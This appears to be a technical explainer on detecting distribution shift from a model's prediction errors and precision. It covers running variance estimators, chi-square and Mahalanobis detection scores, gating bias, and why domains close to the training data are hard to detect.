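# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs from a model's prediction errors and precision, and why domains close to the training data are missed

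## Prediction errors, precision and distribution shift

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing when a machine-learning model receives data unlike its training data. Most models return an answer for any input, and good accuracy on familiar data doesn't guarantee good accuracy elsewhere, so detection requires a signal other than the answer itself. One family of detectors uses the model's prediction errors. If the model forecasts what comes next, these detectors can compare each forecast with what then happens. If the errors start to differ from those on familiar data, the data have probably changed.

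### Predictive models and their errors

A predictive model takes the observations so far, and sometimes a planned action, and forecasts the next observation. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, trained small neural networks to forecast the next state of simulated legged robots from the current state and the motor commands. The state of one of these robots, HalfCheetah, is a list of 17 numbers. A language model forecasts text by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is My Action?*, use a world model, which is a learned simulator of a robot's surroundings. Their model compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and forecasts the next latent state instead of the next image.

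The prediction error is the difference between what the model predicted and what then occurred, one number per dimension:

e = observed value − predicted value

HalfCheetah therefore yields 17 errors at every step. Subtraction doesn't work for text, because a token has no numerical distance from a probability forecast. The usual substitute is surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A token with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise over a passage. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20.

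The mean and variance summarize the errors in one dimension over many steps. The error variance is the average squared distance of the errors from their mean. Both statistics are needed because a model that always forecasts a temperature exactly two degrees too low has an error mean of 2 but an error variance of 0. Precision is one divided by the error variance, so it is high when the errors vary little.

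Suppose a robot's model forecasts a knee angle with a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.1 radians and a walking speed with a typical error of 0.5 meters per second. The variances are 0.01 and 0.25, so the precisions are 100 and 4. An error of 0.5 is ordinary for the speed but very unusual for the angle, where it is five standard deviations. Dividing each error by its usual standard deviation gives a standardized error, which puts the dimensions on a common scale.

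In classification, "precision" has an unrelated meaning. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the number of true positives divided by the total number of true and false positives. If OOD inputs are the positive class, this is the share of flagged inputs that are actually OOD. Papers on OOD detection can use the word for either this share or the inverse variance, but only the inverse variance describes a model's errors.

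### Close and distant domains

The training domain is the source of a model's training data, and data from it are in-distribution. A shifted domain is a source with a different distribution, and its data are out-of-distribution (OOD). *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines near-OOD samples as those close to the training set in the model's feature space, which makes them easy to confuse with in-distribution data. Far-OOD samples are far from the training set and easy to detect. Shifted domains also vary widely in their distance from the training domain, so a whole domain can be described as close or distant in the same way.

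Pythia-160M is a small language model trained on the Pile, a very large and varied collection of mostly English writing. *AP-OOD* (2026) tests how well the model's perplexity separates Pile text from several other sources. Perplexity identifies Twitter posts almost perfectly but does no better than chance on a data set of reports, which is much closer to the Pile by this measure.

In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) trained a world model and a driving policy in simulation, then moved both onto a real one-tenth-scale car. The average prediction error immediately rose sharply, and the car drove jerkily and eventually crashed. After further training had adapted the model to the real car, they pulled socks over the rear wheels to reduce grip. The car slipped and sometimes spun in corners, and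 its reward (the numerical measure of how well it drove) fell by around 20%, but the average error hardly changed. When they checked each variable separately, they found a clear peak in the error for angular velocity. They think averaging over all the variables hid it.

"Close" can thus refer to at least two things, the data or the errors. The definition in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* concerns the data, whereas perplexity and the car's average residual measure errors. The two often go together, but they don't have to. A shift that is close by either measure can still reduce performance considerably, as the socks did.

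### Changed inputs and changed relations

The joint distribution of a model's inputs X and the outcomes Y it has to predict can shift in two ways. In a covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X), the probability of each outcome given the input, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. In the second kind of shift, P(Y|X) changes. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives a medical example in which a new strain of an illness appears and the same symptoms now point to a different diagnosis. Research on data streams calls the first kind virtual drift and the second real drift. Both can happen together.

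For a predictive model, X is the history plus any action, and Y is the next observation. The socks changed the relation between X and Y, so the same speed and steering command led to a different rotation. Driving the unmodified car down an unfamiliar corridor would mainly change X. Moving from the Pile to Twitter probably changes both X and the relation, since the topics and the habits of phrasing differ.

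Prediction errors can change under both kinds of shift, so they do not show which kind occurred. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, tested this on artificial data streams of 20,000 items with a change halfway through. Several standard detectors that monitor a model's errors raised alarms on streams where only the inputs changed, even after Oda had tuned them not to do so on unchanged data. Retraining in response to such an alarm would have used 2,000 labeled examples to raise accuracy from 0.894 to 0.896. Oda also notes that an input shift need not raise the error at all, in which case an error monitor misses it. For OOD detection, this is a more important limit than confusing the two kinds of shift, because a real change in the data goes undetected.

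The meaning of "OOD" varies between fields. In image classification it often means only that the data contain new classes. *COOkeD* (2025) follows this convention, so a familiar class in unfamiliar lighting counts as in-distribution, and a near-OOD data set has new classes but images that otherwise look like the training images. Lang and colleagues' survey of text also concentrates on new classes. A model that forecasts sensor readings has no classes, so a broader definition fits it better. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), data are OOD when the joint distribution of X and Y differs from the one in training. Benchmark results for near-OOD images are therefore a poor guide to how well an error monitor will detect a close domain.

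### The hypothesis

A model trained on one domain should err more, or at least differently, in another, so its errors should reveal the shift. Domberg and Schildbach reason that the world model learns to predict its training domain fairly accurately, so an unfamiliar state should produce a measurable error. They add that the driving policy learned from the same data, so it probably also handles badly any state that the world model predicts badly.

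Monitoring prediction errors is appealing largely because it requires little extra computation or data. If a system already makes forecasts, the monitor adds only one subtraction and a few running sums per dimension. It needs no examples of shifted data and no human labels, because the next observation, which arrives anyway, serves as the label. Systems that act without forecasting need more extra computation. For example, Domberg and Schildbach's policy can choose its commands without looking ahead, so the 15-step forecasts that their monitor checks must be computed separately.

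Each step of the reasoning has an exception, and Li and colleagues describe one for the first. If a robot's motors respond more weakly than they should, the robot moves less on each command, and smaller movements are easier to predict. The model then errs less than usual even though the robot is faulty. A detector that flags only larger errors will miss this, which is why the hypothesis has to include "differently" as well as "more". The drop in error may still be too small to notice.

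The second step looks weaker. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a platform for testing world models, includes an experiment on a simulated pushing task, with 256 trajectories at each of four levels of shift. Stronger shifts produced higher prediction error, as the hypothesis requires, but this is easily mistaken for evidence that the error also predicts whether a plan will work. Errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped, even under strong shift. So prediction error may indicate something about where the data came from but rather little about whether the next plan will work.

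### Origins in filtering and predictive coding

Engineers were using the idea long before neural networks made it popular again. A Kalman filter estimates the hidden state of a system, such as the position and speed of an aircraft, from noisy measurements. At each step it predicts the next measurement and uses the difference between the two, called the innovation, to correct its estimate. *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* (Kalman, 1960) derived an equation for the covariance of the filter's estimation error, which gives the expected size of its errors. By 1975 statistical tests on innovations were an established way to find failures, and *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975) covers them as one of several families of methods.

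Willsky (1984), in *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems*, lays out the logic. The engineer designs a filter on the assumption that nothing has changed. While the assumption holds, the innovations are small and white, meaning that successive ones are uncorrelated. After a change they also contain the effects of a wrong model. The key quantity is the squared innovation divided by its predicted variance, or in several dimensions

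γᵀ V⁻¹ γ

where γ is the vector of innovations and V its predicted covariance matrix. With a single dimension this is simply the squared error times the precision. Willsky also saw where the method would struggle. Telling two models apart is a signal-to-noise problem: the signal is the distance between the models, the noise is the size of the errors that each makes even when it is right, and models that lie close together are hard to distinguish.

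The Kalman filter's V follows from the equations of the system, so an engineer can compute it before any data arrive. A neural network usually has no such formula for its errors. Their normal means and variances have to be measured on training-domain data held out from training, and the monitor then keeps these reference statistics fixed. The statistic is otherwise much the same. Li and colleagues treat the squared error, weighted by its inverse covariance and summed over several steps, as the tool shared by innovation-based diagnosis and current prediction-error monitors.

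The word "precision" came into this area largely through neuroscience. Predictive coding is a theory of the brain in which each level of a hierarchy predicts the activity of the level below and only the errors travel upward. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2022), in *Predictive Coding*, trace it from a 1982 model of the retina by Srinivasan, Laughlin and Dubs, through Mumford's 1992 theory of the cortex, to the simulations that Rao and Ballard published in 1999. Rao and Ballard's model had no precision in it. Precision entered when Karl Friston recast the theory as approximate Bayesian inference with Gaussian distributions. For one error e with variance σ², the quantity that the network minimizes is then

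½ [ e²/σ² + ln(2πσ²) ]

The first term is again the squared error times the precision. The whole expression is the surprise of a Gaussian forecast, the same measure that perplexity averages for text. Millidge and colleagues show that Kalman filtering is a special case of predictive coding under restrictive assumptions, so the link to engineering goes beyond a shared formula. In their account, precision has two roles that fit together badly. It tracks the actual variance of the errors and is updated as errors arrive, but it also represents attention, which can shift much faster than a variance estimate. OOD detection needs precision only in its first role, as a measure of error variance.

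### A running example

A simple case lets us calculate what an error monitor can detect. A model forecasts 64 quantities at every step. In the training domain, its 64 errors are independent of one another and from step to step, and each follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In a shifted domain, the means stay at 0 and every variance is multiplied by the same factor r, called the variance ratio.

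| Domain | Variance ratio r | Standard deviation of each error | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Distant | 1.5 | 1.225 | 0.667 |
| Close | 1.05 | 1.025 | 0.952 |
| Close and simpler | 0.95 | 0.975 | 1.053 |

The last row is a domain slightly easier to predict than the training domain, like the robot with weak motors. For each shifted domain, we calculate the AUROC of a detector that uses only the prediction errors. This is the probability that a random step from the shifted domain gets a higher score than a random step from the training domain.

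Li and colleagues found that the real errors of their frozen world model were correlated over time, so successive steps provided less evidence than the same number of independent errors would. The socks on the model car mostly disturbed a single variable, whereas here all 64 dimensions shift together.

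## Estimating error variance and precision while the model runs

An error monitor needs two estimates of the error variance in each dimension, one for the training domain and one for the data the model is processing now. The estimate for the training domain can use thousands of held-out errors, all with equal weight. The current estimate must discount old errors to follow changes, and it gets noisier as it uses fewer errors.

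### Running averages of squared errors

The textbook formula for a variance takes two passes over the data, one to find the mean and one to sum the squared distances from it. Welford's algorithm, published in 1962, needs only one pass and doesn't store the data. If m is the running mean of the errors in one dimension and S the sum of squared distances from it, the nth error eₙ changes them as follows:

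mₙ = mₙ₋₁ + (eₙ − mₙ₋₁) / n

Sₙ = Sₙ₋₁ + (eₙ − mₙ₋₁)(eₙ − mₙ)

error variance = Sₙ / (n − 1)

If the errors are 0.4, −0.2 and 1.0, the first sets m to 0.4 and leaves S at 0. The second moves m to 0.1 and adds (−0.6)(−0.3) = 0.18 to S. The third moves m back to 0.4 and adds 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so S is 0.72, the variance is 0.72/2 = 0.36 and the precision is 1/0.36, or about 2.8. A model with 64 outputs needs 64 means, 64 sums and one shared count.

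Keeping the sum of the errors and the sum of their squares would be simpler but can lose accuracy. If a badly biased model has errors near 1,000 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance is the difference between two numbers near a million. That difference is only 0.01, too small for 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps only about seven digits. Errors centered near zero rarely cause this problem.

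Welford's algorithm weights every error equally, which suits reference statistics but not the current estimate. After 10,000 steps in the training domain of the running example, 100 steps in the distant domain raise the running variance from 1 to only 1.005.

A sliding window solves this by keeping only the last n errors. Wadinger and Kvasnica (2023), in *Adaptable and Interpretable Framework for Novelty Detection in Real-Time IoT Systems*, run Welford's update backwards to remove the oldest value:

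mₙ₋₁ = mₙ − (e_old − mₙ) / (n − 1)

Sₙ₋₁ = Sₙ − (e_old − mₙ₋₁)(e_old − mₙ)

They apply this to sensor readings, but the arithmetic is the same for prediction errors. For 200 steps and 64 dimensions, the window has to store 12,800 numbers. One very large error also raises the estimate for exactly n steps, and the sudden drop when it leaves the window can look like a second change.

The exponential moving average avoids both problems, and most online trackers use it:

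vₜ = a · vₜ₋₁ + (1 − a) · (eₜ − m)²

Here v is the estimated error variance, so the precision is 1/v, and a is the momentum, a number between 0 and 1. Every step multiplies each error's weight by a. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Models* (2024) gives this as a half-life of −ln 2 / ln a steps, which is 13.5 steps for a = 0.95 and 69 for a = 0.99. Some papers instead write the formula with a smoothing factor, the weight on the newest value, which equals 1 − a. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* passes on a recommendation to use a smoothing factor of 0.2, which is a momentum of 0.8.

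The starting value of v biases the early estimates. If v starts at 0 and a is 0.95, then after ten steps v averages only 40% of the true variance, and the estimated precision is about 2.5 times too high. Dividing v by 1 − aᵗ after t steps removes this bias.

Many implementations also leave out m and average the squared errors directly, as *Detection of Sparse Anomalies in High-Dimensional Network Telescope Signals* (2022) does for residuals with a mean of zero. If the mean isn't zero, this average equals the variance plus the squared mean. The model that always forecasts two degrees too low would get a value of 4 instead of 0. Including the bias may help a detector, since a new bias is also a sign of change, but the reciprocal of the average is then no longer the precision. Macgregor and Harris (1993), in *The Exponentially Weighted Moving Variance*, proposed both a moving variance and a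 moving mean squared deviation for processes that yield only one observation at a time.

### Precision as a learned parameter

A predictive coding network can learn the variance in the same way as its other parameters, by gradient descent on the Gaussian surprise ½[e²/v + ln(2πv)]. A step of size η changes v by

Δv = (η/2)(e²/v² − 1/v)

An error larger than usual raises v, and a smaller one lowers it. *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning* finds where v settles by setting its average change to zero, which gives v = the average of e². Learned precision therefore settles around one over the average squared error, the same quantity that a running average measures. It keeps fluctuating because every new error moves it.

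If the step size is η = 2(1 − a)v², the learning rule becomes the exponential average, Δv = (1 − a)(e² − v). Plain gradient descent keeps η fixed, so how fast the estimate adapts depends on the variance. Near the resting point, the remaining gap shrinks by a fraction η/(2v²) per step. For the robot with a variance of 0.01 for its knee angle and 0.25 for its walking speed, the knee estimate therefore adapts 625 times faster. A step size that works well for the walking speed would make the knee estimate unstable.

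Variances near zero are also a problem, because precision grows without limit as variance approaches zero. The tutorial mentions an earlier model that keeps the estimated variance at or above a floor of 1. The floor has to fit the units of the data; for the knee, a floor of 1 would be a hundred times the actual variance.

Millidge and colleagues note that the theory usually treats precision as changing slowly, at about the same rate as the connections between neurons, and that there has been little empirical work on learned precision in large networks. *Online Generalised Predictive Coding* (Bazargani, Urbas and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that processes each observation only once, updating its estimates of the hidden state quickly and those of the model's parameters and precisions slowly. In simulations it could track a nonlinear system even when its own model had a different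 form. Updating precision slowly makes sense when the noise level is stable, but after a domain shift it delays the signal that a detector needs.

### Variance predicted for each input

The estimators above give each dimension a single variance at any one time. A network can instead output a variance v(x) with each forecast. Training on the Gaussian surprise then raises v(x) for inputs where errors are usually large and lowers it for the others. The Kalman filter also produces a variance with each forecast, which combines the uncertainty of the predicted state with the sensor noise (Or, 2025, *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*).

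Predicted variance estimates how large the error will be, based on training, whereas measured variance summarizes past errors. The predicted variance can change from one step to the next, but a running average of measured errors lags and mixes all recent inputs together. *Uncertainty–guided learning with scaled prediction errors in the basal ganglia* draws a similar contrast between models of dopamine neurons. In an earlier model, a single noise parameter can learn only the variance averaged over all contexts and actions, while the newer model learns the noise separately.

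Suppose a robot's error variance is 0.5 on smooth floors and 1.5 on gravel, and it spent half of its training on each, for an average of 1. If it now spends three quarters of its time on gravel, the measured variance rises to 1.25, although neither surface is new. Dividing each squared error by an accurate predicted variance v(x) corrects for this, so the average ratio stays at 1. If something then changes how the robot responds to its commands, as the socks did to the model car, the inputs may look much the same, in which case the predicted variance hardly changes. The errors grow, so the average ratio rises clearly above 1.

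Far from the training data, however, v(x) is an extrapolation. It may stay low while the errors grow, which makes the shift easy to detect. It may also rise with the errors, so that the standardized errors look normal and the detector misses the shift unless it also monitors v(x). Predicted variance is therefore useful alongside measured variance but does not replace it well.

### The noise of the estimate

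For independent Gaussian errors, the average of n squared errors has a relative standard error of √(2/n). In an exponential average, n doesn't grow with time. Its weights are (1 − a), (1 − a)a, (1 − a)a² and so on, and one over the sum of their squares gives the effective number of samples:

effective samples = (1 + a) / (1 − a)

*Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series* (2026) gives the same formula in terms of 1 − a and notes that this number depends mainly on the smoothing parameter, however much data has gone into the average.

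| Momentum a | Half-life in steps | Effective samples | Relative standard error of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.9 | 5.7 | 59% |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 39 | 23% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 199 | 10% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,999 | 3% |

In one dimension of the running example, the distant domain's 50% increase is about two standard errors at a = 0.95 and five at a = 0.99. The close domain's 5% increase is too small to distinguish from noise at either setting, at roughly a fifth of a standard error at 0.95 and half of one at 0.99. For it to reach two standard errors, the average would need 3,200 effective samples, which corresponds to a momentum of about 0.9994 and a half-life of around 1,100 steps. Combining all 64 dimensions reduces the noise a great deal, but it doesn't help detect a shift confined to one dimension.

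The precision estimate has an additional bias, because the average of 1/v is higher than one over the average of v. At a = 0.95, estimated precision in the training domain is on average about 5% too high, roughly the same as the real increase in the "close and simpler" domain. This bias does no harm if the monitor uses the same estimator for the reference and the current precision, but it matters if the monitor compares a short running average with a reference from a long recording.

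With real prediction errors, the standard error is usually larger than this calculation suggests. If the errors are Gaussian but successive ones have a correlation of 0.8, which decays geometrically as they get further apart, the effective sample size at a = 0.95 falls from 39 to about 9.5, and the standard error doubles to 46%. Occasional very large errors also increase the standard error, because they raise the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardized error. Kurtosis is 3 for a Gaussian, and a kurtosis of 9 also doubles the standard error.

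### A precision tracker built for routing

Wong (2026), in *Affinity Is Not Enough*, uses an exponential average of squared errors inside a mixture-of-experts network. Such a network contains several subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sets how much each contributes. Standard routers weight the experts by how well they match the input. Wong also weights them by their recent accuracy, which the network tracks for each expert i:

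vᵢ[t] = a · vᵢ[t−1] + (1 − a) · MSEᵢ[t]

precisionᵢ[t] = 1 / (vᵢ[t] + 0.0001)

MSEᵢ is the expert's mean squared error on the current batch of 512 examples. The default momentum is 0.95, v starts at 0.5, and the small constant keeps the precision below 10,000.

Wong tested the tracker on a small regression task with four experts and added noise to each one's output. The precision settled at 13.5 for the expert whose noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, at 3.1 for the two with 0.5, and at 0.43 for the one with 1.5. Noise of 0.1 alone would give a precision of 100, so most of the least noisy expert's error variance (1/13.5, or 0.074) must have come from elsewhere, presumably from its imperfect predictions.

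At step 500 Wong swapped the noise levels of the best and the worst expert. The precision of the formerly best expert fell from 13.6 to 5.5 almost immediately, and within 20 steps it was below the other expert's. The precision of the newly accurate expert took about 100 steps to rise from 0.43 to 10.7. The formula causes this asymmetry, because one large squared error can multiply a small variance, whereas a large variance can fall by at most 5% per update at a = 0.95. An estimator of this kind therefore detects a large rise in error much sooner than a large fall. Wong reports that a momentum of 0.70 shortens adaptation from about 100 steps to about 20 but makes the estimates noisy.

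Those times should be similar in another system with the same momentum and an equally large change, but the noise in the estimate will differ. Each of Wong's updates averages 512 errors, so at a = 0.95 the estimate effectively uses about 20,000 errors and has a relative standard error near 1% if they are independent and Gaussian. For a single robot that produces one error per dimension at each step, the relative standard error is 23%.

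Wong built the tracker for routing and didn't test it as an OOD detector. It improved routing on this task, where the final loss after the swap was 0.073 with the tracker and 0.154 without it. In a separate routing task where the relevant experts were about equally reliable, it made almost no difference. The swap changed the two experts' precisions by a factor of about 30, compared with a factor of 1.5 for the distant domain in the running example. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a running precision can follow a drastic change, but not much evidence that it can follow a small one.

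### How an adaptive estimate absorbs a shift

A router benefits from precision that keeps adapting. In an OOD detector the same adaptation can hide the shift. Suppose a monitor divides each squared error by the running variance. In the training domain the result averages 1. When the data change to the distant domain it jumps to 1.5, but the running variance then starts to rise as well. After k updates, ignoring sampling noise,

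v = r − (r − 1)aᵏ

mean squared standardized error = r / v

| Updates since the shift | Frozen variance | a = 0.99 | a = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 14 | 1.50 | 1.41 | 1.19 |
| 45 | 1.50 | 1.27 | 1.03 |
| 90 | 1.50 | 1.16 | 1.00 |

With a = 0.95, the standardized errors look almost normal after 45 steps, even though the model is still in the distant domain. The evidence of this is now the drop in precision from 1 to about 0.69, which a monitor can detect only if it has stored the earlier value.

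That is the reason for freezing the reference statistics. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a monitor for the scores of a classifier that flags unsafe text. The monitor fixes its reference distribution before monitoring begins, which the paper calls critical for the validity of its statistical tests. But freezing also makes any mistake in the reference permanent. A variance estimated from 200 independent errors is typically off by 10%, which is twice the close domain's shift. Reducing that inaccuracy to 1% takes about 20,000 independent errors.

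Frozen statistics also become outdated as sensors age and seasons change, and a monitor may eventually raise alarms about conditions that its operators consider normal. A compromise is to let the baseline grow slowly. *Sequential monitoring for distributional changepoints using degenerate U-statistics* (2025) compares detectors that keep a fixed baseline with one that adds older observations to it. The larger baseline can make the test stronger, but a weak change that the detector doesn't catch quickly may become part of the baseline. This is most likely with close domains, since they take the longest to detect.

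Another option is to run a fast and a slow estimate side by side. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (2012) does this for a classifier's stream of right and wrong answers. According to *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), the detector reports a change when the fast average exceeds the long-run error rate by a chosen number of standard deviations, and a warning at half that distance.

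The same idea works for error variance. With momentums of 0.95 and 0.999, the ratio of the fast to the slow estimate peaks at about 1.44 some 70 steps after the shift to the distant domain, then falls to 1.2 after 700 steps and 1.05 after 2,000. The comparison can therefore detect a shift, but after a while it no longer shows that the model is outside its training domain. It also misses a shift so gradual that the slow average keeps up with it.

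### Discarding large errors before updating

One way to protect an adaptive reference is to update it only with data that look normal. *DINAMO* (2025), a monitor for particle physics experiments, compares the histogram from each new run with a reference histogram and updates the reference only if the run counts as good. Wadinger and Kvasnica's detector also learns only from samples it classifies as normal, unless more than 99.46% of recent samples are outliers. It then treats the change as permanent and learns from the outliers too, so by design it comes to classify data from a lasting, severe shift as normal.

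Even without the exception, almost all the data from a mild shift enter the reference. With a limit of three standard deviations in one dimension, 98.6% of the errors from the distant domain pass as normal, compared with 99.7% in the training domain. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) found something similar in experiments on industrial control systems. In some cases, the monitor paused its updates during periods of frequent alarms but still lost its ability to separate attacks from normal operation.

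Discarding large errors also biases the estimate when nothing has changed. Kalman filters often use a validation gate, which ignores any measurement whose squared innovation, divided by its predicted variance, exceeds a threshold. For these filters, Or derives the size of the bias. The accepted innovations still average zero, but their covariance shrinks by a constant factor that depends only on the threshold and the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, a gate that accepts 95% of normal measurements shrinks the covariance to 0.842 of its true value, and a 99% gate shrinks it to 0.953. A 95% gate shrinks it to 0.76 in one dimension but only to about 0.98 in 64, so gating the whole vector biases the estimate much less than gating each dimension separately.

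The bias can reinforce itself if the estimated variance also sets the gate. A smaller estimate narrows the gate, which then rejects more of the large errors and reduces the estimate further. For Gaussian errors in one dimension, if the variance for a nominal 95% gate is repeatedly recomputed from the errors the gate accepts, the estimate settles at about 0.47 times the true variance. The gate then rejects 18% of ordinary errors instead of 5%.

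In 1,200 simulated tracking runs of 120 steps each, Or found a milder version of this problem. A filter that tuned its noise level on accepted measurements estimated a scale of 0.797 when the correct value was 1. Dividing the accepted squared innovations by the known shrinkage factor brought the scale to 1.042 and reduced the position error. The simulations used a correctly specified linear model and Gaussian noise, so gating alone explains the bias.

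For OOD detection the correction is not enough, because a fixed gate removes more of a wider distribution. In one dimension of the distant domain, a 95% gate set on the training domain reduces the variance from 1.5 to 0.90. The same gate reduces the training domain's variance to 0.76, so the ratio between the two appears to be 1.19 instead of 1.5. Dividing both variances by the same factor doesn't change that ratio. The gate also rejects 11% of the errors in the distant domain, compared with 5% in the training domain. A monitor should therefore compute its current variance from every error, including those that the gate keeps out of the filter or the reference.

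## Turning error statistics into a detection score

At every step of the running example, the monitor has 64 new errors and a reference mean and variance for each. To rank inputs or raise an alarm, it has to reduce these to one number. Which shifts it can detect often depends as much on the formula for that number as on the quality of the forecasts.

### The sum of squared standardized errors

The most common score squares each standardized error and adds the results:

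Q = Σ (eᵢ − mᵢ)² / vᵢ

Here mᵢ and vᵢ are the reference mean and variance of dimension i, so each term is a squared error times its precision. This is Willsky's statistic for uncorrelated errors. Tracking engineers call it the normalized innovation squared.

If the errors are independent and Gaussian, Q follows a chi-square distribution with 64 degrees of freedom, whatever the units of the individual errors. Q then has a mean of 64 and a standard deviation of 11.3, and it exceeds 83.7 on 5% of steps in the training domain. If the alarm threshold is 83.7, 76% of steps in the distant domain raise an alarm, because Q averages 96 there. In the close domain Q averages 67.2, so only 8.9% of steps raise an alarm.

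Weighting by precision stops the noisiest dimensions from dominating the score. The robot in the first section had error variances of 0.01 for its knee angle and 0.25 for its walking speed, so its unweighted squared errors add up to 0.26 on average. If the knee joint starts to fail and its error variance quadruples, that sum rises only to 0.29, a change that is easy to miss among the ordinary fluctuations in speed. The weighted sum rises from 2 to 5 on average.

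The weighting also makes real changes in a noisy dimension harder to detect. *Wavelet-Packet-based Noise Signatures With Higher-Order Statistics for Anomaly Prediction* (2025) derives that a mean-shifting fault changes the score little if it affects only directions that normally vary a lot. A constant bias of 0.25 meters per second in the robot's speed forecasts adds 0.25 to the average score, while a bias of 0.25 radians at the knee adds 6.25.

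The chi-square threshold is reliable only if its assumptions hold. If the errors have a kurtosis of 9 instead of 3, the standard deviation of Q doubles to 22.6, and ordinary steps exceed 83.7 much more often than 5% of the time. A threshold taken from the scores of held-out training-domain data is safer.

### Correlated errors

The Mahalanobis distance replaces the 64 variances with the full covariance matrix Σ of the errors:

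D² = (e − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − m)

Without correlations, D² equals Q. Suppose two standardized errors have a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because they belong to neighboring joints. If both are +2, Q is 8 but D² is only 4.2, since these errors usually rise together. If one is +2 and the other −2, Q is still 8 but D² is 80. Using the full covariance therefore detects departures from the usual correlations between dimensions, which Q misses.

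It also needs far more reference data. A 64-dimensional covariance matrix contains 2,080 distinct numbers, and inverting it magnifies any inaccuracy in them. With a matrix estimated from 200 independent steps, new data from the training domain score about 95 on average instead of 64. That is almost as high as the distant domain would score with a perfect reference. Estimating only the 64 variances from the same steps gives an average of 64.6. Scores for shifted data are inflated too, so the ranking suffers less than the threshold. With fewer than 64 steps, the matrix has no inverse. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a test suite for detectors that monitor trained agents, add a small constant to the diagonal when the matrix is nearly non-invertible.

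### Weighting by the model's own predicted variance

If the model predicts a variance v(x) with each forecast, a score can divide by v(x) instead of the reference variance. *uLEAD-TabPFN* (2026), a detector for tabular data, predicts these variances with a small network trained on normal data, which reduces false alarms where normal data are noisy. Similarly, *VariaFlow* (2026) generates several healthy-looking reconstructions of a medical image and divides the difference between image and reconstruction by the spread among the reconstructions. This lowers the score of healthy anatomy that naturally varies, but it also lowers the score of a diseased region if the reconstructions vary there.

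An unfamiliar domain can escape detection in the same way. If the predicted variance in the distant domain rises from 1 to 1.5 along with the actual error variance, it offsets the larger errors, and Q has the same distribution as in the training domain.

In *Trustworthy Prediction with Gaussian Process Knowledge Scores*, Butler, Feng and colleagues (2025) examine this problem in Gaussian process regression, where the predicted variance typically grows away from the training data. A common rule flags any outcome more than three predicted standard deviations from the forecast. As the variance grows, the limit widens and the detector misses more anomalies. To address this, they calculate what share of the model's initial variance the training data have removed at each input. If that share is too low, the detector doesn't test the outcome and returns "unknown", which is the useful answer for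 OOD detection. In an experiment with 50 training points and 1,000 test points, this considerably improved detection on the remaining inputs. They leave open how to choose the cutoff.

The Gaussian log-likelihood offers a partial solution. Its negative is the Gaussian surprise from the first section, which combines each squared standardized error with the logarithm of the variance, summed here over the 64 dimensions. If the variances are frozen, the logarithm is constant and the surprise ranks inputs exactly as Q does. If the model predicts them, the logarithm adds a penalty for high uncertainty. In the example above, where both variances rise to 1.5, the average surprise increases by 13.0, or 2.3 standard deviations. With frozen variances, Q rises by 2.8 standard deviations. But the penalty also applies to noisy inputs that are familiar. For the robot that spent half its training on gravel,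 the surprise would be higher there than on smooth floors, although both surfaces are equally familiar.

Keeping the two signals separate may work better. *Uncertainty-aware Human Mobility Modeling and Anomaly Detection* (2024) scales the prediction error by the predicted noise and uses the model's uncertainty about its forecast as a second component. This worked better than prediction loss alone or than simply adding the error and both kinds of uncertainty.

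Predicted variances can also be wrong on all inputs. *Real-Time Detection of Anomalies in Large-Scale Transient Surveys* (2021) studies objects in the sky whose brightness changes. Its neural network overestimated its uncertainty so much that the researchers multiplied the predicted standard deviations by 0.2. Where the predicted uncertainty is much larger than the measurement error, this makes the squared score about 25 times larger. A constant factor can't correct uncertainty that rises only on unfamiliar inputs.

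A detection score can work well even if it uses only the model's closest prediction. Mittag and colleagues tested a detector that samples many possible next states from several probabilistic models and takes the smallest squared error among them. When the forecasts are wide, the samples are spread out, and one may fall near the actual outcome by chance. The detector still had the highest average AUROC of the eight they tried on a simulated lunar lander, at 0.874 across nine kinds of disturbance.

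### Errors that are smaller than usual

A threshold on high values of Q is one-sided because only unusually large errors can raise an alarm. In the "close and simpler" domain, where every variance falls to 0.95, Q exceeds 83.7 on 2.5% of steps, half the alarm rate in the training domain. Ranking by Q therefore wrongly places this domain as less anomalous than the training domain.

A two-sided test also raises an alarm when Q is too low. With limits of 43.8 and 88.0, it still flags 5% of steps in the training domain, and flags 5.6% in the simpler one. This gain is small, and the higher upper limit reduces detection from 76% to 67% in the distant domain and from 8.9% to 6.3% in the close one.

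Two-sided tests are routine in filtering. *Real-time Estimator of Actuator Control and Health (REACH)* (2026), developed for an eel-like soft robot, averages the normalized innovation squared over a window and compares the average with a lower and an upper limit. A high average indicates a biased filter, and a low one indicates a filter that overestimates its errors. The second conclusion doesn't hold if a gate has already removed the large innovations, as Or points out.

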